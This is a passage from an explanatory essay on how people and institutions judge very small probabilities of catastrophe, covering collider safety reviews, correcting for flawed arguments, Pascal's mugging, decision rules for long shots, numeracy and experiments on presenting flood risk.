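The Brookhaven physicists had made a similar mistake. In the first version of their review, they wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suggests they may have been misled by how strongly the Moon's survival rules out a much larger risk. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, cosmic rays would have made only about one dangerous strangelet there,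 and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. The Moon's survival is therefore hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

After Kent's criticism, they removed the phrase and declined to judge what risk was acceptable. Their revised bounds for ten years ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, depending on the assumptions about strangelets. The weakest bound would allow 60,000 expected deaths. Kent mistakenly reported this bound at twice its correct value and did not correct the error until 2015.

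People also disagree about how small a risk is acceptable. Some at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, discussed accepting any risk well below that of extinction by an asteroid, which is about one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an existing danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. He extrapolated from British limits on radiation from nuclear waste to a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year, a million times lower than the asteroid risk.

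The argument resumed with CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons at much higher energies. By then, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory had undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's argument that accelerators could not make black holes. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already caused as many comparable collisions as 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and as about 10³¹ programmes in the visible universe. They expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once. In case one did not, they relied on Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), which argued that cosmic rays would have created the same black holes inside white dwarfs (small, dense stars), and that the dangerous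 kinds would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

Neither paper gives a probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk.

### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a number like this is not the probability of the catastrophe. It is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument behind the number is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the total chance of X is the chance of X with a sound argument plus the chance of X with an unsound one. Each part is the probability of that state multiplied by the probability of X in that state:

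P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe X given that the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is 1 in 1,000, and the risk of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes slightly under one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

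With the same two assumptions about flaws, other estimates change as follows:

| Risk if the argument is sound | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |

Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong hardly changes estimates of ordinary risks, but it limits how low an estimate of a very small risk can go. Mangano's figure and one in a billion lead to almost the same corrected estimate, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility of error.

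When an estimate is already close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it can raise it a lot but lower it only slightly, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues agree with the objection that, in general, an error could just as easily have made an estimate too high as too low.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked at retractions, in which a journal withdraws a published paper, to estimate how often scientific arguments contain serious flaws. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions were for honest mistakes.

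Ord and colleagues also distinguished three ways an argument can fail. First, the calculation may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on them. Second, the model may leave something out. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected the reactions of the lithium-7 in the bomb. Third, the underlying theory may be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

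None of these rates comes from physicists checking a calculation about a possible global catastrophe, and Ord and colleagues concede that the hard sciences may be less prone to error than biomedicine. But Dar and colleagues' supernova argument has about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, which is over a million times the argument's upper limit on the annual risk.

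The collider papers are better evidence, since critics have found several faults in a small number of them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, identified another after RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is biased evidence that cosmic catastrophes are rare, because even if they were common, anyone alive to observe a planet's history would be on one that had survived. They proposed using the Earth's age instead. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed some 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place at most once in a billion years. The Brookhaven review implied that natural events create the same risks at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators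 below 10⁻¹² per year.

Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the correction itself contained a basic error. A planet's chance of surviving its first 4 billion years is the same whenever it forms, so its formation date is not evidence of how often planets are destroyed. The reply is convincing for strangelets and black holes, but less so for the collapse of empty space, which would also have prevented later planets from forming in the region it destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the Earth's age for that scenario, since they could cite the survival of other planets and old stars as evidence against the others. Kent's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the factor of 1,000 falls to 10 on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review.

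In everyday research, scientists can ignore a hypothesis that has a 1 per cent chance of being right. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, another of Kent's papers, warns that this is unsafe when they are trying to rule out a global catastrophe, because even a one-in-a-million chance of error is then far too high to ignore.

### The number nobody can supply

The weakest part of the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it, so they work backwards from an acceptable number of deaths. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They consider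 it overconfident to assume such a low value without a good argument, and conclude that the safety report should not be the final word.

There are reasons to think that P(X|not A) is much lower than 1 in 1,000. Most flaws in a safety argument have no bearing on whether the danger is real. An error in the supernova calculation, for example, would remove one reason for confidence without making strangelets any easier to produce. Jaffe and colleagues made this point about their own bounds, arguing that the assumptions that defeat the cosmic-ray argument would not make a dangerous strangelet more likely at RHIC. So P(X|not A) should be close to the risk that a well-informed physicist would have estimated without the report. If that physicist gave each of the four conditions for a dangerous strangelet a 1 in 100 chance, and the conditions were independent, the risk would be 1 in 100 million.

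Those hundredths are guesses too. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post about arguments that rely on small chances of very high stakes, objects to giving implausible claims a "nontrivial" probability without substantial new evidence. This criticism applies to anyone who picks 1 in 1,000 because it sounds modest, and also to reassuring figures. Before the first atomic bomb tests, scientists at Los Alamos studied whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance were above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no probability in the Los Alamos analysis and asked the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question. Bethe thought that Compton had invented the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

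Independent arguments reduce the need for this number. If two arguments each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise the black hole analysis for combining arguments in this way. A black hole would be dangerous only if it failed to evaporate, lost its electric charge and grew quickly. A charged black hole would stop inside the Earth even if a cosmic ray had created it, so billions of them would have accumulated by now without visible harm. According to Ellis and colleagues, the process that removes the charge relies on much the same physics as evaporation. This makes a disaster less likely, because a black hole that failed to evaporate would probably keep its charge too.

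The arguments for collider safety are more independent of each other than their authors are. Mangano helped to write both the white dwarf paper and the CERN review, and all but one of the review's five authors worked at CERN. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team estimate the risk and another try to prove that the danger is real. The safety analysis also needs to be repeated for more powerful colliders. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) does this for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy of the LHC.

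The Earth has survived both RHIC and the LHC, but this does not settle the dispute. Ord and colleagues also expected it to survive, and it probably would have even if the risk had been 1 in 1,000.

### Challenger

For the space shuttle, the outcome is known and both numbers in the formula are available. On 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its seven crew members. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recounts the dispute that preceded it. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned of a disaster six months earlier, and the night before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

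NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 274 years and expect to lose only one. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Suppose that before the accident someone was 99 per cent sure of the official figure and thought the engineers' figure applied otherwise. The formula gives 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 9,100 per flight, which is 11 times the official risk. *Challenger* was on the shuttle's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 1 in 4,000 on the official figure and 22 per cent on the engineers' figure. After the accident, this person should be only 10 per cent sure of the official figure. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, a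 rate close to the engineers' estimate.

The case shows how badly an official estimate can fail, but it is famous because the shuttle was lost, so it does not show how often such estimates fail. The engineers who knew the seals best had also described the fault in advance, whereas Ord and colleagues are concerned with flaws that nobody has noticed, and so no engineers could offer a second estimate.

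### Pascal's mugging

If a small chance of error makes a near-impossible disaster worth attention, it may seem that people can't dismiss any risk. Ord and colleagues consider the complaint that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel.

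In 2007, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a harder version, which he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if you refuse. The name refers to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs every earthly loss. In a 2009 version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fabulous reward the next day. Pascal does not believe him, but accepts a tiny chance that he is telling the truth. The mugger only has to promise a large enough reward to make handing over the wallet the better bet. If Pascal puts the chance at 1 in 10²⁰, a promise of 10³⁰ happy days is worth 10 billion days in expectation.

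The formula treats this case and the collider in the same way, but doubt has opposite effects:

| | Collider report | Mugger's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the outcome if the argument is sound | 1 in a billion | Nearly certain |
| Chance of the outcome if it is not | 1 in 1,000 (assumed) | Almost zero |
| Effect of more doubt | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |

P(X) is an average of the chance of X if the argument is right and the chance if it is wrong, weighted by how much one trusts the argument. Doubting the argument moves this average towards what one would have believed without it. Doubt therefore raises the estimate in a safety report, which argues for an unusually low probability, and lowers the estimate for a mugger's claim, which nobody would otherwise believe.

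Doubt alone does not defeat the mugger, though, because he can always promise more. Doubt would defeat him if every tenfold increase in the promise made it at least ten times less believable, since the expected value would then stop growing. This seems sensible for a promise that anyone could make, but the laws of probability don't guarantee it. The reply about the pencil doesn't fully work either. Another being might punish Pascal for paying, but when the stakes are 10³⁰ days, even a slight difference between the tiny probabilities of reward and punishment leaves a vast expected gain on one side.

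Price discusses the objection because his essay is about catastrophic risks from AI, which he thinks critics dismiss too easily. He answers that the probabilities experts claim for such disasters are far from tiny, so the comparison with Pascal's mugging doesn't apply. That answer depends on the experts' estimates being sound. It is harder to tell whether the collider dispute is a case of Pascal's mugging, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing 6.5 billion people is 6,500 expected deaths. But Ord and colleagues asked for more analysis, not money, and physicists could examine the proposed mechanisms, whereas Pascal cannot check the mugger's powers.

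### Rounding down

The simplest remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero before calculating expected value, so that Pascal can refuse the mugger however much he promises. Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus proposed this in 1714. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and named it Nicolausian discounting.

No threshold is the obvious choice. The French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 in 1777, because that was about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which he thought no such man worried about. The US Supreme Court gave one in a billion as an example of a risk too small to regulate. A risk just below any threshold is ignored, while one just above it counts in full, so a slight revision of an estimate can completely change a decision.

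Small risks also add up. Suppose a rule rounds any probability below 1 in 100,000 to zero, and a factory takes 10,000 separate one-in-a-million risks of a fatal explosion. Each risk rounds to zero, but the chance of at least one explosion is about 1 per cent. The risk of driving without a seat belt builds up over a lifetime in the same way. Describing events in more detail makes the problem worse, because almost any event can be divided into parts that each fall below the threshold. In a lottery with 10 million tickets, every ticket's chance of winning rounds to zero, although one of them must win.

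A defender can apply the threshold to the total risk instead of to each part. But then someone has to decide which risks to add together and over how many years, and that decision may affect whether the total falls below the threshold. A company could bring its risk below the threshold by assessing each of its factories separately.

Rounding a tiny probability down to zero makes sense only after correcting for model error. Suppose a government ignores any risk below one in 10 million. If it applies that threshold directly to a safety report's figure of one in a billion, it ignores the hazard. If it first allows for a flaw in the report's argument, the earlier assumptions give one in a million, and it has to act. However, nobody can supply the number this correction requires.

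### A rule that ignores only some long shots

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) looks for a rule that lets people refuse the mugger without a fixed probability threshold. He also considers charity. Bostrom once estimated that future civilisation might support 10⁵² human lives. If that estimate has a 1 per cent chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point saves 10³⁰ lives on average. (Bostrom's own result was 10²⁰, a slip that does not affect his conclusion.) A donor who followed the expected value would choose that tiny reduction in risk over any programme that reliably saves people today.

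Tarsney's rule is that a rational person should never choose a stochastically dominated option. One option dominates another if, for every level of success, it offers at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and a better chance for some. By itself, the rule settles very few choices. For example, a 10 per cent chance of saving 20 lives does not dominate saving one for certain, because it is more likely to save nobody.

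The comparison changes when a person cares about the total good in the world and is unsure how much there will be regardless of her choice. Suppose a donor's forecast of the lives that everyone else will save is off by 100 on average, in either direction. The table compares three options by the chance that the total will reach various levels, assuming that large errors are fairly common (a Laplace distribution):

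| Total compared with her forecast | Save 1 life for certain | 10% chance of saving 20 | One-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 200 below | 93.30% | 93.36% | 93.23% |
| At least equal | 50.50% | 50.91% | 50.00% |
| At least 200 above | 6.83% | 6.92% | 6.77% |
| At least a billion above | 0% | 0% | 0.0001% |

Now the 10 per cent chance of saving 20 lives is at least as likely as the certain life to reach any given total, so the rule requires her to take it. The long shot has by far the highest expected value, at 10,000 lives, but it is more likely to reach only enormous totals. The rule allows her to refuse it, however large the prize. In this example, a gamble must have at least about a 1 per cent chance of success to dominate saving one life.

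The threshold this rule produces depends on what the donor knows. If her forecast were off by a million lives on average, the required chance would fall to about one in a million. The less she knows about the world, the smaller the chances she has to take seriously. Someone trying to predict the entire future of civilisation might have to take very small chances seriously. The result also depends on the shape of her uncertainty. If her errors followed a normal distribution, the certain life would be slightly better at avoiding the very worst totals, and neither of the first two options would dominate the other.

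Tarsney argues that anyone who judges actions partly by the total value in the world cannot avoid this kind of uncertainty. The rule is less useful to a homeowner who cares about one house.

### Every rule has a cost

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2023) that every rule for choosing between tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs has unpleasant consequences. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. Accepting seems sensible, since the prize is ten times larger and the added risk is tiny. Each later offer again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life that has about a 1 in 5 × 10²¹ chance of paying out,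 and will almost certainly die at once.

There are three ways to respond:

- Accept every exchange, as expected value requires. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless, because it gives up something good and certain for almost no chance of anything.
- Refuse at some point, which they call timid. Somebody who rounds down at one in a million accepts 13,808 exchanges and refuses the next, although it is no worse a bargain than the others.
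- Say that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. This gives up the principle that if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

Tarsney's rule is timid in their sense, because it permits a refusal once the probability is small enough. Beyond the devil's bargain, timidity may also lead a government to pass up an enormous benefit to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

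The paradox's three options need not be equally bad. Most people would rather be timid than die with a worthless ticket, and a timid rule can refuse gambles only at odds so long that it never affects ordinary decisions. But anyone who adopts such a rule has to justify the point at which it starts refusing.

### Which of these responses people already show

Rounding tiny probabilities down to zero is the remedy closest to ordinary behaviour, although few philosophers would set the threshold as high as 1 per cent, a risk that some laboratory participants would not pay to insure against. People also tend to apply their threshold to one risk at a time, such as a single car trip, and this version of the rule fails when risks add up. They are also inconsistent, since a person who ignores one small danger may pay far too much to avoid another.

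People who distrust an engineer's tiny figure are also making something like the correction for model error. Under the assumptions used earlier, a risk that officially falls from one in a million to one in 100 million falls by only about half after the correction. The correction does not fully justify people's identical responses to the two nuclear waste risks, because the corrected risks would still differ about fivefold. It does not justify the prices people named to avoid an electric shock at all.

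People probably refuse a mugger out of distrust rather than by calculating stochastic dominance. Distrust is a sound reason when the mugger's promise is the only evidence. Some people also respond as in the third answer to the devil. In a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky, students chose between pairs of gambles from a series, each offering a slightly larger prize at slightly worse odds than the one before. Some preferred the larger prize at every step, but chose the better odds when they compared the first gamble with the last. Tversky had selected the students because they seemed prone to this pattern, so the experiment shows that it occurs but not how common it is.

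## Numeracy, calculation and better presentation as remedies

Several errors in the earlier cases look like failures to handle a number. People who would pay the same to remove a risk of 1 in 10 million as a risk of 1 in 100,000 had the right figure but used it poorly. If that is the cause, people who are good with numbers should make fewer of these errors, and clearer presentation should help everyone else.

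### Who is good with numbers

Numeracy is skill at understanding and using numbers, including probabilities. Researchers usually measure it with a short test. In a typical question, people work out how many of 1,000 people will win a prize if each has a 1 per cent chance (the answer is 10). Some researchers ask people to rate their own ability instead, which is quicker but also measures confidence. Most of the tests are too easy to show differences in numeracy among doctors or financial professionals.

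Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and Decision Making*, ran four experiments comparing more and less numerate people. In one, students could win by drawing a red bean from either of two bowls. The larger bowl held more red beans but offered worse odds (for example, 9 in 100 rather than 1 in 10). The less numerate students were more likely to be drawn to the larger bowl. Psychologists call this denominator neglect, because people consider the number of winning beans (the numerator) but give too little weight to the total (the denominator). According to the British magazine The Psychologist, general intelligence, which the researchers also measured, did not explain the difference.

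In another experiment, some participants read about a risk concerning patients as "10%" and others as "10 of every 100". In slides summarising the work, Peters gives an average risk rating of 2.5 for less numerate people who saw the percentage. Less numerate people who saw the frequency, and more numerate people who saw either format, averaged between 3.7 and 3.9. The experiment had only about 46 participants, or a dozen in each group, so it is better evidence that format matters to less numerate people than of how much it matters.

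### Attention without calculation

According to the summary of earlier research in *Does Fear Increase Search Effort in More Numerate People*, numerate people rarely calculate expected values, but they take longer over a choice and gather more information about outcomes and probabilities. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* likewise attributes their advantage in decision-making more to careful deliberation, a more precise feeling for what a number means and a grasp of the gist than to abstract reasoning.

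In *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk*, Peters finds that less numerate people rely more on their emotions, mood and trust in scientists and officials.

A precise feeling for numbers can sometimes mislead. Peters and colleagues found that numerate people liked a bet more when the researchers added a tiny possible loss, even though this made the bet worse. The loss apparently made the prize look large by comparison.

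*Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk* reports a more serious counter-example. Respondents chose between a deal with a certain effect on jobs and a risky one. When the outcomes were described as jobs gained, 67 per cent chose the certain deal, but when they were described as jobs lost, 59 per cent chose the risky one. More numerate people were more likely to make the majority's choice in both versions, so the wording affected them more. This is the same framing error as in the experiment about 600 people and a disease, whereas the 2006 experiments had found numerate people less affected by changes of wording. One possible reason for the conflict is that turning "10%" into "10 of every 100" takes a single step, while noticing that two pairs of gambles are identical takes several, which someone focused on the numbers on the page may never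 take.

### Feared outcomes

Fear makes people overweight small probabilities more. In *Feeling the numbers*, Petrova, van der Pligt and Garcia-Retamero (2014) had people decide whether to insure an object at various probabilities of losing it. Some read a neutral description of the object and others an emotional one. Those who read the emotional description overweighted small probabilities more, and their fear accounted for the difference.

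Traczyk (2015), a conference poster, estimated the size of such an effect. The weighting curve's main parameter, which is 1 when there is no distortion, was 0.60 after neutral material and 0.52 after unpleasant material, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap. In the usual two-parameter formula for such curves, those values give a 1 per cent chance a weight of about 6 per cent and 8 per cent respectively. The distortion was about 40 per cent larger after unpleasant material, but most of it was also present after neutral material.

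Numeracy seems to help even when people are afraid. In the insurance experiment, numerate participants' weights were closer to the true probabilities and their feelings responded more to the risk. *Too Worried to Judge*, a study of medical decisions, also cites findings that numerate people's fear varies more nearly in proportion to the probability of a loss, and that less numerate people find it harder to combine probabilities with outcomes when the subject is emotional. This suggests that numerate people's fear is better matched to the probability rather than suppressed.

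Another remedy targeted the fear directly. Petrova and colleagues asked some participants to think about how they would cope with losing the object and what good might come of it. The extra overweighting disappeared, and decisions moved closer to the standard theory, especially among numerate people. *Self-Distancing Reduces Probability-Weighting Biases* reports a benefit from another exercise, in which people consider their situation from a distance. The coping exercise may be harder to apply to cancer or a nuclear accident, because these are much worse than losing an object and few people could list any good consequences of them.

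### Comparisons that give a small number meaning

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, looked for a way to make very small probabilities easier to judge. They described chemical plants with different probabilities of a serious accident and compared the risks with others, such as death in a car crash, to see whether people could tell which plants were safer. According to Sunstein, people offered about the same amount for insurance against risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000, although the largest risk is more than 100 times the smallest. The researchers concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. Sunstein says the presentation that worked gave a great deal of information about comparison scenarios, placed along a probability scale.

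On such a scale, someone who cannot judge how bad a risk of 1 in 68,000 is can still see that it is closer to one familiar danger than to another. A brief comparison helps less. Sunstein also cites surveys about oysters and pesticide residues in which the amount people offered to pay hardly varied with the probability of harm, and one about hazardous waste in which they offered less for larger reductions in risk.

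The comparison has to seem fair as well as clear. In 1988, the American chemical industry's trade association published Covello, Slovic and Sandman's *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, a manual to help plant managers explain their risks. Sandman later wrote that the worst comparisons in it compare a hazard that outrages people with one that does not, and that these fail most when people are already angry. A manager who tells neighbours that his plant is safer than their cars may be right about the number of deaths, but he does not address their complaint that nobody consulted them. This fits the experiments on nuclear waste and radon, in which comparisons removed only part of the effect of outrage.

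Making a number easier to judge can also mislead people. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment by Paul Slovic and others on new airport safety equipment. One group valued equipment that would save 150 lives. Other groups valued equipment that would save between 85 and 98 per cent of 150 lives. People who saw only one description gave higher values to any proportion above 90 per cent than to saving all 150. Saving 98 per cent sounds nearly perfect, whereas 150 lives is harder to judge with nothing to compare it to, so people valued saving 147 lives (98 per cent of 150) more highly than saving 150.

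### Combining risk over many years

A house with a 1 per cent yearly chance of flooding has a 74 per cent chance (0.99^30) of staying dry for 30 years, the length of a typical American mortgage. The chance of at least one flood is therefore 26 per cent. In general, if a yearly chance p stays the same for n years and each year is independent of the others, the combined chance is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Adding the 30 yearly chances gives 30 per cent, which is slightly too high because it counts a house that floods twice as two houses.

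The term "100-year flood" makes this arithmetic easy to miss. Kunreuther, Meyer and their co-authors report that residents who have just had one often conclude that another is not due for a while, although the chance the next year is still 1 per cent. They suggest telling a company that its plant has a 1 in 4 chance of an earthquake over 25 years instead of a 1 in 100 chance each year, because managers then take the risk more seriously. The 25-year chance is actually about 22 per cent.

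Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested whether such a figure changes what people do. In each round, online participants held the equivalent of $95 and could pay a small premium or take a 1 per cent chance of a loss of $35 or $45. Some saw the one-year chance of 1 per cent and others the 30-year chance of 26 per cent. One participant in 100 received real money based on their choices. The table shows the estimated share who chose protection in the first round, when the premium equalled the expected loss:

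| Experiment | Participants | Saw 1% in one year | Saw 26% over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble with no story | 1,076 | 58.4% | 70.1% |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62.2% | 77.4% |
| Flood insurance, with losses carried forward | 1,051 | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Flood insurance, residents of flood-prone counties | 1,019 | 72.0% | 77.7% |

The gain was smallest among the people who most needed the information, perhaps because most of them would have insured anyway.

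### Whether the effect survives experience

In the three experiments with ordinary online participants, the effect of the 30-year figure stayed about the same size over all 15 rounds, whether or not participants saw a loss. It might have faded, because people who can watch outcomes tend to stop attending to stated odds. Participants learned after each round whether the loss had happened, even if they had insured against it. Some saw a loss in round 4, some in round 11 and some never.

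Among residents of flood-prone counties, the gap vanished in the round just after a flood, when those given the 30-year figure were 2 percentage points less likely to insure than those given the one-year figure. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that insured people tended to drop their cover right after a flood while uninsured people bought it, and the 30-year figure had put more people in the insured group. A warning that persuades more people to insure can therefore also leave more people likely to drop their cover after a disaster.

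The experiments show that watching outcomes over fifteen rounds on a website does not cancel the effect of the 30-year figure. Real policyholders, however, renew after months of thinking about other things, and half of new flood policies lapse within a few years. The experiments do not test whether people still remember the figure when the fourth annual bill arrives, and Chaudhry and colleagues leave that question to field research.

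### More insurance or better decisions

The premium in these experiments covered one year, but many participants saw only a 30-year probability of loss. Someone who compared a 26 per cent chance of losing 45,000 talers (the experiment's currency) with a premium of 450 talers would think the insurance was a great bargain. The fair comparison is with 30 premiums, which total 13,500 talers.

The results suggest that some people made this mistake. One experiment raised the premium to 1,000 talers a year, nearly three times the expected loss of 350. By Bernoulli's rule, a person whose whole fortune was the 95,000 talers in the game should pay no more than about 436. Fewer people bought insurance at the higher premium, but showing the 30-year figure still raised purchases from roughly 43 to 57 per cent. The increase was just as large as when the price was fair.

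An obvious remedy is to show people both the one-year and the 30-year probability. Among flood-prone residents who never saw a loss, people shown both insured 3 percentage points more often than people shown only the one-year figure, and about 2 points less often than people shown only the 30-year figure. A little over half of the 30-year figure's effect therefore remained when people could also see the yearly risk. Chaudhry and colleagues take this as a sign that the longer horizon informs people as well as swaying them. The differences were statistically significant only in an analysis that pooled all 15 rounds and treated each person's choices as independent, which overstates how certain the results are.

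A later experiment with 1,081 people varied the horizon while keeping the yearly risk at 1 per cent:

| What participants read | Insured in the first round |
|---|---|
| 1% over 1 year | 55.6% |
| 5% over 5 years | 69.7% |
| 10% over 10 years | 71.6% |
| 26% over 30 years | 72.9% |
| 87% over 200 years | 72.4% |

The five statements describe the same risk, so people who converted them correctly would insure equally often in every row. The rates are similar in the last four rows but not in the first. Five per cent may be enough for people to notice a risk, which would fit the threshold some people seem to apply in insurance experiments. Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that for yearly risks of 1 per cent or more there is little need for a horizon beyond five or ten years. With these short horizons, though, purchases dipped just after the stated period ended, in the sixth round among people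 who had read the five-year figure and in the eleventh among those who had read the ten-year figure, as if they thought the danger had passed.

### Denominator neglect in a new format

Presenting a probability in a different format can change which denominator matters without making people use it. In a 30-year probability, that denominator is the number of years. The last of the six experiments tested whether people take the number of years into account. Each of 2,303 participants read a probability between 1 and 87 per cent, over either 10 or 200 years, and then made one decision.

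A 26 per cent chance over 10 years is about 3 per cent a year, while the same chance over 200 years is about 0.15 per cent a year. At the previous experiment's price of 350 talers to cover a loss of 35,000, insurance would cost a third of the expected annual loss with the 10-year horizon and more than six times the expected annual loss with the 200-year horizon. Yet when the stated probability was below 50 per cent, people bought insurance about as often with either horizon. Above 50 per cent, they bought it less often with the 200-year horizon. Overall, raising the stated probability by 10 percentage points raised purchases by about 4 points with the 10-year horizon and 2 points with the 200-year horizon. People therefore understood that the horizon mattered but adjusted for it far too little.

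This gives whoever presents a risk some power over the response. Suppose pollution from a factory is expected to kill one person a year among its 10,000 neighbours. The annual risk is 1 in 10,000 for the neighbours and about 1 in 340 million for the average American, and both figures are correct. *Ratio Bias and Policy Preferences* (2016) describes a political example, a survey experiment in which replacing a ratio with an equivalent one considerably raised or lowered support for education and tax policies.

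### Where a clearer number stops helping

Stating a risk over a longer period works by raising the probability to a level people notice, so it works for floods but not for the rarest catastrophes. A one-in-a-million yearly chance comes to only 0.003 per cent over 30 years, and takes about 51,000 years to reach 5 per cent. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest presenting a 0.1 per cent yearly risk as 18 per cent over 200 years, but warn that people may ignore a period that seems unreasonably long. For car crashes, officials can instead add up each person's tiny risk across a population and present it as a number of deaths. They can't do this for a disaster that strikes everyone at once, such as a large asteroid impact, because there is no larger group to add the risk up over.

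The formula also needs a yearly probability that stays the same. If a warming climate steadily raised a house's yearly flood risk from 1 to 2 per cent over a 30-year mortgage, the combined chance would be about 36 per cent, not the 26 per cent that a constant 1 per cent risk gives. Where nobody knows the yearly figure, the combined chance is also a guess. Skill at calculation does not help with model error either, since a correct calculation based on a flawed safety report still gives an unreliable result.

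A precise figure can hide the uncertainty behind it. *Appendix B Tables List*, an appendix to the chemical industry's manual, warns that published risk statistics lose their qualifications as one writer copies them from another, and so come to look more certain than they are. It adds that a slightly wrong estimate can still be useful for comparing risks that differ by a factor of 10 or more. That is a sensible standard for rare disasters, where estimates are rough but the differences between hazards are often enormous.

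Reassuring information can also increase worry. Sunstein cites studies in which people became more worried about a very unlikely risk after discussing it, even though the discussion consisted mostly of trustworthy assurances that the danger was tiny.

### Whether training helps

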